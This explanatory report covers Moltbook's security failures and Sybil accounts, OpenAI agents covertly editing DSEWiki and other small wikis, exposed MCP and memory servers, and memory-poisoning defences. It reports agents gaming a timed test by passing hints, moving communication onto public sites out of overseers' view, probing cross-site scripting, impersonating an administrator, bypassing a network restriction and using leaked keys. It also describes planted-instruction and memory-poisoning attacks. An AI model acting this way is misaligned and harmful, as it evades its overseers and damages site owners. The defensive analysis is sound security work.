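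Wiz argues that on a site like this, write access is far more dangerous than leaked data, because an altered post can carry planted instructions to thousands of agents. Securing the keys first was still reasonable, because nobody can take back a key once a stranger has copied it. But an operator who tests only whether outsiders can read the data may think the repair is finished while outsiders can still change it.

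Securing the tables didn't cancel the keys that people had already copied, so Moltbook took the site offline and reset every key, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 44 hours.

### Stolen keys, altered posts and invented accounts

With a stolen API key, an attacker could post and send messages as any agent, including well-known ones with a lot of karma. The database stored the keys in readable form. If Moltbook had stored only a hash of each key, as many sites do with passwords, people who read the table couldn't have used the hashes as keys. However, someone who could also write to the table could have replaced an agent's hash with the hash of a key they chose. The reset made the stolen keys useless, but it didn't show which earlier posts had been made with them.

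An attacker could edit the database directly, including old posts, without any agent's key. Suppose an agent had posted a popular guide to organising files. A stranger could replace the text with an instruction to upload those files somewhere, and the post could keep its author's name, votes and approving comments. Resetting the keys neither prevents nor reverses such edits. Client-side signatures would have revealed them, but only to readers who checked the signatures against public keys obtained from outside the database.

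Wiz points out that the votes and karma scores from this period are doubtful too. One account in the exposed data had 502,223 karma and 18 followers. That doesn't prove anyone tampered with its score, but an agent that used karma to decide whom to believe would have trusted this account more than almost any other.

Mass registration didn't depend on the database flaw at all. According to Wiz, anyone could create millions of agents with a simple loop, because nothing limited the rate. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher whose name appears in the test post, has claimed that he had a single agent register 500,000 accounts. Wiz's report doesn't include this claim, so it rests on his word. If it is true, one agent created about a third of all the accounts:

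1,500,000 agents ÷ 17,000 owners ≈ 88 agents per owner

(1,500,000 − 500,000) ÷ 17,000 ≈ 59 agents per owner without Nagli's

Most of the accounts had never posted. Husain's *What is Moltbook?* reports that the site's public counter showed 1,562,349 agents and 113,360 posts in early February. Even if each post came from a different agent, about 93% of the agents had never posted.

This makes a Sybil attack possible. Adding row-level rules and resetting the keys does not reduce the risk, because every account involved would have a genuine key. To reduce it, Moltbook would have to limit how quickly anyone can register or how many agents one owner can claim.

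### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be founding a religion and discussing how to talk without humans watching. These posts are evidence of how agents behave only if agents wrote them. Wiz found that a person could publish an "agent" post with one ordinary web request, and that the site had no way to tell whether a person or an agent had written it.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told The Independent that the posts were probably a mixture of some written by people, some written by AI, and some written by AI on topics people had chosen. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that Stewart traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to people's marketing accounts, or to posts that had never existed on the site. It also cites an analysis of the first three days that described the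 authorship of the content as "fundamentally ambiguous".

Some posts don't fit either category well. In a comment on the newsletter Import AI, a reader who claims to run the bot behind one highly upvoted post said it was an older chatbot with no general ability to act as an agent. Claude had written a script that connected it to Moltbook and made it post from time to time. The reader attributed the upvotes to the site's poor engineering. Nobody appears to have verified these claims, but such a script would be easy to write.

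Li tried to distinguish agents from people by timing. When its owner leaves it alone, an OpenClaw agent posts at fairly regular intervals because of its heartbeat. Prompts from the owner disrupt this rhythm. From these patterns, Li concluded that people were behind the overwhelming majority of the viral stories.

Timing is useful evidence about large numbers of accounts but weak evidence about any one post. A person's script running on a timer can look like an agent left alone, while a real agent looks irregular if its owner closes the laptop at night. Regular timing also doesn't show who chose the subject, since an owner could tell an agent once to write about starting a religion and then leave it alone for a week.

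Because anyone could change the database, a post that an agent made may also no longer contain the agent's words. Researchers could compare copies of the site made at different times, but this would reveal only the edits made between two copies. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) used data that ended at 11:30 UTC on 31 January, about 12 hours before the first fix. There is no particular reason to think that vandals changed much of it, but nobody can confirm from the data that they didn't. Moltbook or Supabase may have logs that would help, though neither seems to have published any.

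### Spam and missing replies

Studies of Moltbook describe what the accounts posted more reliably than they show how agents behave. Holtz collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 active accounts from the site's first three and a half days. Of the messages, 34.1% were exact duplicates, and seven texts accounted for 16.1% of all messages. Several of those texts promoted cryptocurrencies. Holtz couldn't tell whether some of the repetitive text came from coordinated spammers or from language models stuck in a loop. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in a dataset that ran into early February.

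*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) divides the site's early history into three phases. In the second, Moltbook's operators deleted 54,914 posts as spam, or 69.3% of the total. Spam then fell to 1.9%, but the average number of comments per post also fell, from 31.7 in the first phase to 8.3 in the second and 1.7 in the third, in under two weeks. Novelty wearing off explains part of the decline, but the paper argues that it doesn't explain all of it, because comments kept falling after the number of posts had levelled off.

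Researchers also remove spam in different ways, so their totals are hard to compare. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) covers the period up to 8 February and excludes any post that appeared more than 1,000 times, which leaves 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments. A spam rate calculated from these totals would be too low, as would one calculated from data collected after the deletions.

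The agents commented quickly but seldom talked to each other. In Holtz's data, 94.6% of posts received a comment, usually within half a minute, but hardly any comment received a reply. When one agent had commented on another's writing, the other had done the same in return in about 20% of cases. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 60 days and 11.25 million comments, found this in only 2.69% of cases. More than half of those comments were on 0.16% of the posts, where a handful of bots left short, formulaic replies.

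Posts were also more likely to go unnoticed as the site grew. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 59.6% of posts had no comments and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that communication on Moltbook was typically one-to-many, while Reddit users exchanged ideas in both directions much more often.

An agent looking for information on Moltbook can infer very little from the lack of an objection to a claim, since most comments drew no response whether they were true or false. On an active forum, other members may correct a false claim, and a reader can see the correction below it.

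Planted instructions are harder to count than duplicates because ordinary posts also ask agents to try a tool or join a community, so a search for commands finds harmless requests as well as attacks. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises research that found appeals to "liberation" used to get around agents' safety training, and groups of agents extracting API keys. Zenity Labs placed harmless requests on the site and reported that over 1,000 agent installations in more than 70 countries acted on them. This shows that a stranger's post could steer many agents in early 2026, but it doesn't show how many posts were hostile.

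### Where the figure 0.935 comes from

FLOP Labs judges Technocore's rooms partly by the share of messages that were not followed by a post under another name. It writes in the README that "Moltbook's terminal value was 0.935" but gives no source.

The figure almost certainly comes from Holtz, who found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. However, his data covers the site's first few days, so it can't be a terminal value. It also leaves out the posts themselves, nearly all of which received a comment. Counting posts and comments together gives a lower share:

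unanswered comments: 0.935 × 115,031 ≈ 107,554

unanswered posts: 0.054 × 13,875 ≈ 749

share of all messages: 108,303 ÷ 128,906 ≈ 84%

Later data does support a figure close to 0.935 for comments. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* found that 6.6% of comments were replies to other comments. Each reply answers exactly one comment, so at least 93.4% of comments went unanswered over the 60 days.

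The comparison with Technocore is still misleading, because its rooms don't record which message a writer is answering. Suppose two bots take turns posting "I am present" until a room has 200 messages. Only the last message has nothing after it from the other bot, so the room scores 1 ÷ 200, or 0.005. That is far below Moltbook's 0.935, so the room looks much livelier, even though neither bot has responded to anything.

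### Moltbook under Meta

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, according to TechRadar. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. By then the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents. The 60-day study counted 172,737 that had been active, about 6% of that number.

The site has some controls that it lacked in January. Ting et al. (2026) planned to collect 10,000 posts through the official API for *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, a paper from May, but obtained only 3,050, partly because of strict rate limits. These limits slow down programs that read the site, but the operator may not limit registration. Each post in their data also had fields for whether it was spam and whether it was verified.

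A "verified" mark might show only that somebody with an X account claimed the agent. That person could still have typed the post or could own hundreds of other agents. The mark might instead mean that the account passed a test that is easy for a language model and tedious for a person, but a person could have a model take the test and then write the posts by hand. The published studies don't settle whether Meta has introduced a stricter identity check since the purchase. An agent that reads Moltbook should treat a verified post as text from a stranger until the agent's operator knows what the mark certifies.

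## Public wikis edited by OpenAI's agents

DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, is about 25 years old and had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's LLM agents edited it roughly 17,000 times, mostly to pass each other hints for a timed test. Unlike Technocore and Moltbook, which invite agents to post, DSEWiki was open to edits so that programmers could improve its pages.

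The edits became widely known on 4 September, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters the same day, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that the researchers had found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents.

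### Six weeks of edits

noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a consultancy's summary of the report, describes the test as a series of questions about US statistics, with a few seconds to answer each. According to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a story by the news agency dpa-AFX, the time allowed fell sharply from the second round on, and some agents got questions that others had already answered. An agent that knew which question came next could therefore prepare for it. The researchers don't know whether the test was part of training or evaluation.

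OpenAI meant the agents to read the web without posting to it, but the access it gave them for reading also let them edit some old wikis.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and noze give these dates from the report:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make their first test edits, on a practice page of another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DSEWiki |
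| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 22 June | The edits stop abruptly |
| 26 June | 33 network addresses attributable to OpenAI visit the wiki |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

The agents made 13,000 edits in seven days, an average of about one every 47 seconds. At that rate, they matched the wiki's previous ten years of edits in 15 minutes.

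### Why the counts differ

News stories give totals from 15,000 to 18,000, partly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 13,000 | Edits in the week from 16 June |
| More than 15,000 | Agents' edits on DSEWiki, according to Reuters |
| About 17,000 | Edits on DSEWiki, according to noze |
| About 18,000 | Messages on all the wikis in the original report |
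| 14,591 | Revisions in the published dataset |

If noze's figure for DSEWiki is right, the other wikis in the report received about 1,000 of the 18,000 messages. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) and the dpa-AFX story attribute all 18,000 to DSEWiki, probably by mistake. Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki* gives the DSEWiki total and the overall total separately.

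The last number comes from *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical study of the data the researchers released. It counts 4,579 pages and 3,103 labelled agent identities, whereas the report mentions more than 3,700 names. Lost text may explain some of the gap. According to noze, DSEWiki keeps only edits of more than 64 characters and another wiki keeps only those of more than 100, so the researchers couldn't recover some deleted pages. They rebuilt others from the edit history and removed personal information before publishing them.

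The reported durations differ for a similar reason. The period from 11 May to 22 June is exactly six weeks. Including the last burst in July makes it nearly eight weeks, which some outlets round to two months. The figure of "three months" appears to come from counting May, June and July.

### How the researchers identified OpenAI

About half the writers used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but a prankster could have chosen those names. The posts also read like the work of agents under test, because the writers called each other agents, worked faster than people can and concentrated on narrow technical questions. This suggests that an AI company was responsible for the posts, but doesn't show which one.

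The wiki's public server logs are better evidence. noze reports that 98.5% of the DSEWiki edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. These edits are unlikely to have come from a person at home, but anyone with a credit card can rent a machine on Azure, so they could have come from another customer running many agents. The other 1.5%, about 255 edits, could have come from a person at home.

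The visits to a forgotten German wiki on 26 June are harder to attribute to a hoax because they came from 33 of OpenAI's addresses. Unless automated crawlers made these visits, somebody at the company had probably traced something to the wiki.

The visits don't show that OpenAI stopped the agents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped after people connected with OpenAI visited the site, and that the researchers inferred from this that staff had intervened. In noze's timeline, however, the visits came four days after the edits stopped, and Reuters also places them after the episode. OpenAI may well have ended the test on 22 June, but unless there were earlier visits, the order of events isn't evidence that it did. The last burst of edits came five days after the visits.

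Ars Technica reports that the researchers made an educated guess in naming OpenAI, which the company then confirmed. This confirmation is better evidence that OpenAI's agents edited DSEWiki than any of the logs, because the company had nothing to gain by claiming the edits.

### What OpenAI confirmed and disputed

Before the report came out, OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't respond to findings it hadn't seen. It later acknowledged the "wiki incident" in a statement on X and called it misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow people's intentions. According to dpa-AFX, OpenAI confirmed only that the agents were its own and didn't comment on the details of what they had done.

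OpenAI also didn't say when it had found out. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the July breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison points out that this denial is narrow, but he also finds it hard to understand why OpenAI would try to cover up something when the evidence was on public websites.

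OpenAI and outside experts also disagree about whether the agents tried to hack the wiki. Some posts discussed cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page to run in other visitors' browsers. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the agents' tampering amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI rejected that description. The attempts failed, according to CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board*.

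Ars Technica says the agents' task was probably a test of hacking ability. The posts don't fit this well, since they are mostly about workforce and health statistics. If the agents were only doing research, their interest in the wiki's security flaws is more worrying, because nobody had asked them to look for any.

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when OpenAI sent it. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act gives providers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, and a website's owner doesn't learn from them who has been editing the site.

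### The moderator's work

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, said DSEWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. He told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI had not been in touch. He held the people and organisations behind the agents responsible, not the agents themselves, which he thought were doing what their makers had created them to do.

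Hours of work is plausible from the numbers. If removing a page takes ten seconds, removing all the pages in the published dataset takes nearly 13 hours:

4,579 pages × 10 seconds = 45,790 seconds ≈ 12.7 hours

Some of those pages are on other wikis, but the calculation excludes any page the moderator had to remove more than once. The agents noticed the deletions and kept creating pages faster than the moderator could delete them.

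Deleting the pages also made the investigation harder, because the posts and the server logs were almost the only evidence available outside OpenAI. Moderators who find thousands of strange posts naturally want to remove them, and those who know how and have the time could export a copy first.

A site-wide limit on edits might have helped. A wiki that gets two edits a year loses little by accepting at most 50 a day, and the agents would then have made at most 350 edits in their busiest week instead of 13,000. They could still have used up each day's allowance and locked out human editors, but on a site this quiet, people might not have noticed for weeks. Requiring an account would have been less reliable if anyone could register, since dpa-AFX reports that the agents created at least one account. Proof of work would also have worked poorly, because the agents ran on rented cloud machines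 that could outpace an ordinary visitor's laptop.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* said DSEWiki was unavailable soon after the story broke but gave no reason. The operator may have taken it down, or a surge of curious visitors may have overloaded the server.

It isn't clear what the owners could claim from OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* doubts that they could sue under US hacking law, because it requires an intentional act and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the edits. A site with an Austrian host may have other options.

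### Taking answers from strangers

An agent that opened DSEWiki in June found notes from thousands of writers and had no way to identify them. The posts suggest that agents used the notes anyway. In one post that noze quotes, the writer listed the states that had come up so far in a set of questions about the US workforce: Massachusetts, Connecticut, Michigan and West Virginia. The writer asked agents that were further along to add the next states, and agents with a different sequence to say so.

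A hint about the next question is fairly safe to accept from a stranger. The agent can look up figures for the state it mentions in advance, and it learns whether the hint was right when the question arrives. A ready-made answer is riskier, because an agent with a few seconds to reply can't check it and may never learn that it was wrong.

Readers couldn't judge a writer by its record. noze writes that each agent ran for less than an hour and shared no memory with the others. The 18,000 messages appeared under 3,700 names, or about five per name. Friedman and Resnick's "dues" couldn't work on DSEWiki, where every writer was a newcomer, because they depend on newcomers staying long enough to become established members.

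Some agents corrected mistakes. One posted a correction to its measurement of how long its session would last, because it had started measuring late and its clock had run at a different speed from the test's. This openness, like the request to report a different sequence, helps readers when the writers are honest.

None of the coverage mentions a deliberately false answer, but this is only weak evidence that the answers were reliable. The researchers and journalists were looking for collusion, and a wrong number for one state's workforce wouldn't stand out among thousands of posts. The coverage also doesn't mention any agent checking another's answer against the original statistics, or give the number of shared answers that were right. Someone could check the answers, since the questions concern public statistics and Willison has turned the released data into a searchable database.

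The agents had no obvious reason to deceive each other, but for a month anyone else could have posted on the same pages. An outsider who used the name OpenAIResearcher and copied the style of the posts would have looked like another agent. On 20 June one agent posted instructions for getting round a network restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported that they had worked. The writer of the second post is also unknown, and the same agent could have written both. If the report is true, an agent followed a stranger's technical instructions on OpenAI's systems. A hostile outsider could have posted a command that sent the agents' files to an outside address, though there is no report that anyone did.

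Confirmation by several agents may not make an answer much more reliable. noze attributes the agents' cooperation to their shared training, since copies of a model tend to do the same thing when they face the same problem. If so, they may also misread a table in the same way, and agreement among nine of them is weaker evidence than agreement among nine people.

In the one clear impersonation described in the coverage, agents posted under a name almost identical to that of a human DSEWiki administrator. CPO Magazine reports that they replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. Technocore's ban on non-Latin letters in names would have prevented this substitution, although agents there could have typed the administrator's exact name. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why the agents used the name. It could have fooled both human visitors and other agents, and the real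 administrator had no signature or other mark to tell the two apart.

### Other sites

Within hours of the report, other people began finding similar posts elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed six sets of findings. All the investigators they spoke to agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23.

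The investigators looked for text identical to posts on DSEWiki, for similar usernames, and for work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. A long identical passage from the same week is good evidence that the same group of agents wrote both posts, while a similar username is much weaker evidence. Some searches were automated. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own agent and told it to look for the same names and phrases. Such a search may well return some false matches. Axios adds that most of the finds consist of a handful of posts each, that much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

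Many of the sites belong to individuals or small groups. They include a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up for a high school course in 2008, two Polish tech workers' personal websites, wikis about puzzle games, and a hobbyist site about text-editing software. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July. A teacher could delete that many edits in a few minutes, but would have to notice them first.

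Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get public crime statistics from an FBI website. Agents also requested one address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Those requests left their crime-data queries in a log that anyone could read, along with an access key that its owner had already leaked once.

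Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, argues in Import AI (2026) that agents will increasingly create their own ways of communicating as they become more capable. If he is right, the owners of small open sites can expect agents to use their sites for this more often.

On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had also edited its wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the attack wasn't a successful hack and that Wikimedia discovered the activity itself. Wikimedia has engineers who can trace that much traffic. The owners of the chemistry wiki and the other small sites didn't answer Reuters' messages, and some may still not know that agents wrote there.

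## Agent memory and tool servers left open to anonymous callers

The agents on DSEWiki kept no memory between runs, so they left their notes on a public wiki. Many other agents keep theirs on a memory server, a program that stores what an agent has learned and returns it in later sessions. If strangers can write to that server, the agent may mistake their text for its own notes.

### What memory servers and tool servers do

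mcp-memory-service is a free memory server that people run themselves. In an example on PyPI's *mcp-memory-service* page, an agent called "researcher" stores the fact that a service accepts 100 requests a minute, and an agent that later searches for "API rate limits" gets this fact back. The search works by meaning, so a memory can turn up whenever its subject does. Several agents can share one store. One user's five OpenClaw agents even exchange messages through it, by adding an agreed tag to a memory. The server also tags each memory with whatever agent name the client sends, which is a self-asserted name.

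A tool server lets agents operate other software, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. On request, the server sends the agent's software each tool's name, description and parameters, and the agent calls the one it needs. Some servers sign in to the database with their own stored password. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* calls these privileged proxies. A stranger who can reach one needs no database password because the server supplies it.

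When an agent reads a message board, its operator can tell it that strangers wrote the posts. A memory planted by a stranger appears among the agent's own notes, and there is usually no other reader to object to it. A stranger who can call tools directly doesn't need to deceive an agent, and can delete customer records, for example, by calling a tool that deletes them.

### CVE-2026-50027

mcp-memory-service has one group of web addresses, or routes, for individual memories and another for uploaded documents. Both write to the same store. The memory routes demanded credentials. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50027 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the document routes demanded none before version 10.67.1, even if the operator had configured a key or a login.

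Corgea's *mcp-memory-service* reproduces the security advisory, which includes a test on a server with a key configured:

1. The tester requested the memories without the key, and the server refused.
2. The tester stored a memory using the key.
3. The tester uploaded a file through a document route without the key, and the server accepted it.
4. The tester deleted the memory from step 2 through another document route, again without the key.
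5. The tester looked for that memory using the key and found it gone.

The fourth step deletes every memory with a given tag, so an attacker has to know or guess the tag. That may not be hard when tags are words such as "api" or an agent's name. Read access was more limited, because the document routes exposed only recent uploads.

The program's developers add a credential check to each route separately, and nobody had added one to the document routes. They fixed this by reusing the checks that already protected the memory routes. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-50027* reports that the four routes that upload or remove documents now require write permission, and the three that show status, history or content require read permission. Developers still have to remember to add a check to each new route. A basic check on the whole group of routes would keep anonymous callers out even if someone forgot.

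By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine. The flaw therefore mattered most to operators who had opened the server to a team and set a key to protect it. The developers advised these users to upgrade immediately, according to NewReleases' *github doobidoo/mcp-memory-service v10.67.1*. The quick-start example on PyPI turns authentication off, which is fairly safe on a laptop as long as the server isn't opened to the network.

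The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *mcp-memory-service* (2026), rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. It includes a 17 August assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which listed no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack. Operators might not notice an attack, since a planted memory can look like any other. Upgrading doesn't remove text that strangers have already stored or restore what they deleted, so anyone who exposed an older version should also check the store.

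OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2622* (2026) describes a related flaw in the same program's MCP route. The server authenticated callers correctly, but its authorization check required only read permission to run any tool, including the tools that store and delete memories. The developers fixed this in version 10.65.3. An operator who had tested only the memory routes would have seen the server correctly refuse unauthorised writes, while both of the other ways in were open.

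### How many servers are exposed

Wiz surveyed MCP servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet:

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| MCP is in use | 80% | Cloud environments |
| At least one MCP server is exposed | About 1 in 6 | Environments that use MCP |
| Server gives an anonymous caller its full tool list | About 70% | Exposed servers |
| Server returns real data when a tool is called | About 42% | Exposed servers |
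| Server exposes a sensitive system behind it | About 10% | Exposed servers |

Multiplying the first two rows (0.80 × 1/6) shows that about 13% of all the environments expose a server. Wiz doesn't give the number of environments or servers, or explain how it selected them. It also sells cloud security, so it benefits if readers find the results alarming.

A server for public documentation should list its tools and return data to anyone, and Wiz acknowledges that many servers allow anonymous access by design. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide to serious exposure than the 42%. One server in the survey returned a named person's retirement-account balance without a login.

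The survey has no figure for anonymous writes. Wiz found tools for deleting applications from an access-control system and for texting a whole group of people, but didn't call them because the calls might have worked.

Some exposed tools are agents that can run commands on the server. One of these agents refused when Wiz asked for its cloud credentials, but provided them after Wiz described the request as a routine check.

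Wiz attributes much of the problem to MCP's history. The first widely used version had no authentication. The standard added it in March 2025, but nearly all the servers in the survey still used the original version. Misuse is also hard to detect afterwards, because the database receives an ordinary request from the usual server with the usual password.

Microsoft reported in May 2026 that 15% of remote MCP servers let anonymous callers reach sensitive internal data and operations. The figure comes from Defender for Cloud, a security product that Microsoft sells. Microsoft counted remote servers and Wiz counted servers exposed to the internet, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Wiz's 10%. Neither company defines "sensitive" precisely.

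Microsoft also found unsafe default settings in other software for agents:

- Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines, put itself on the internet without a login when people installed it with its official package for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Visitors could run commands with almost full control of the cluster. Attackers exploited this, and Mage AI has since turned authentication on by default.
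- kagent, which runs agents on Kubernetes, isn't public by default but has no login by default either. If an operator exposes it, anyone can ask its agents to install malicious programs.
- AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's own tool for building groups of agents, has the same combination of defaults. An exposed copy showed its owner's keys for AI services in plain text.

The last two are fairly safe until an operator changes one network setting, and the operator may not know the software has no login.

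### Memory poisoning

An attacker can plant a memory even without an open memory server. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets text into an agent's memory in one session that will steer the agent in a later one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever somebody mentions backups, and the agent saves a note of this in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list.

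A filter for malicious text may not flag such a note. Louck tested this by having a language model score memories for maliciousness and varying the score at which the system blocked an action. At the strictest setting no attack succeeded, but the system blocked every legitimate action too. When the system allowed every legitimate action, at least 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

Another defence is to record which sources each memory came from, but attackers can disguise the source using methods that Louck calls laundering. When an agent summarises a web page, the summary may lose its link to the page. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text, making the tool appear to be the source. An attacker can also plant several memories that agree with each other.

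### Binding a memory to its origin

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, places a separate monitor program between the agent and its memory. When the agent saves a memory, the monitor labels it by the channel the text came through: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. Any claims in the text about itself do not affect the label. The monitor also labels a summary of untrusted text as untrusted, and does the same for the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

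The agent can still read untrusted memories. The monitor intervenes when the agent tries to do something consequential, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. For an email containing the customer list, it would do the following:

1. It takes the value that matters for security, here the recipient's address.
2. It checks whether any untrusted memory the agent retrieved suggested that address. If none did, it allows the email.
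3. Otherwise it counts the independent trusted sources that support the address, and allows the email if there are at least two.
4. If there are fewer, it allows the email only if the user has just approved it. The approval works once and only for that exact action.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate keys, separate administrators and no shared source of data. A company's own register and its bank might qualify. A thousand Moltbook accounts repeating the address would not count, because none of them is a trusted source. This avoids the Sybil problem because the operator decides in advance which sources to trust, acting as the kind of central authority that Douceur considered necessary.

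The guarantee is that no memory from an untrusted source can cause a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves the action. This assumes the monitor labels every memory correctly, the trusted sources are independent, and the attacker can't forge the user's approval.

Louck checked the guarantee with software that explored all 3,270 states of a small model with three memories and up to two sessions. A further argument, partly by hand, extends the result to larger systems. But the model permits an action only when the guarantee's own condition holds, so it is unsurprising that the check passed. It is harder to establish whether a real server assigns the right labels.

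With CVE-2026-50027, for example, TMA-NM could have prevented a stranger's upload from causing a payment if the monitor had labelled uploads as untrusted. If the monitor had been built on the assumption that only the user could reach the document routes, it would have labelled the stranger's file as the user's. TMA-NM could not have restored deleted memories in either case.

### The tests and their limits

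Louck tested five approaches on eight models from six companies. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead:

| Approach | Memory planted directly | Laundered memory |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 68% |
| Judging how trustworthy the text looks | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking what each memory came from | 0% | 47% |
| Controlling data within a session but trusting stored memory | 84% | 68% |
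| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The TMA-NM defence stopped all 192 attempts of each kind, though this result is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding up to 2% of the time. In a second study it stopped all 4,032 attempts, while 31.2% succeeded without a defence. With Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it.

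These zeros are less impressive than they look, because a fixed rule that blocks every unsupported action will stop any attack that depends on an unsupported action. Louck also wrote the rules for the competing approaches, and the fourth approach fails partly because it treats stored memory as safe by definition.

TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action in the main test, which is a more informative result. In the second study, agents completed 95.9% of their tasks with or without TMA-NM. When Louck removed the step that counts trusted sources, the completion rate fell to 77%. The legitimate actions in the main test had enough trusted sources behind them, but nobody has measured how often that is true in ordinary use. When an action has too few, the user has to confirm it.

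Louck also let the attacker take over trusted sources. No attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one source, but 67% succeeded when it controlled two independent ones. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks, and Louck recommends at least three for large payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

The monitor also has to detect that a value came from an untrusted memory. If an attacker splits an address across two memories and the agent joins the halves, the monitor may not detect where the address came from. In the second study, the monitor relied on matching text, which Louck acknowledges an attacker could evade.

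TMA-NM doesn't protect the agent's answers. A planted memory can still lead an agent to tell its user that a malicious package is safe, and the user may then install it.

### PerMIT hides untrusted memories from the agent

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai et al., 2026) addresses this gap by hiding untrusted memories from the main agent. A second model, which has no tools, searches them. The main agent receives only a handle, a reference it can pass to a tool without seeing the text behind it. Before the text reaches the agent or a tool, the user or a language model acting as a verifier reviews the exact value and its source on a confirmation screen. PerMIT trusts only what the user typed or what has been confirmed this way, and treats all tool output as untrusted.

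This leads to two guarantees. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one the user typed or one that somebody confirmed for that tool. The second concerns the agent's behaviour in two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted memories:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is everything the confirmation screen displayed, plus the decisions, and Beh is what the agent did. If the displays and decisions match, the hidden memories cannot have made the agent behave differently. Jiang and colleagues checked the core of both proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proofs cover runs of any length but don't establish that anyone made good decisions at the screen.

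PerMIT is stricter than TMA-NM about what the agent sees but looser about approvals. An approval in TMA-NM covers one action, while an approval in PerMIT lets the agent use the same value with the same tool again. Suppose a user approves an outside address for a newsletter and later approves the text of a customer list for an email to the accountant. The agent could then email the list to the newsletter address without asking, because the user has approved both values for the email tool.

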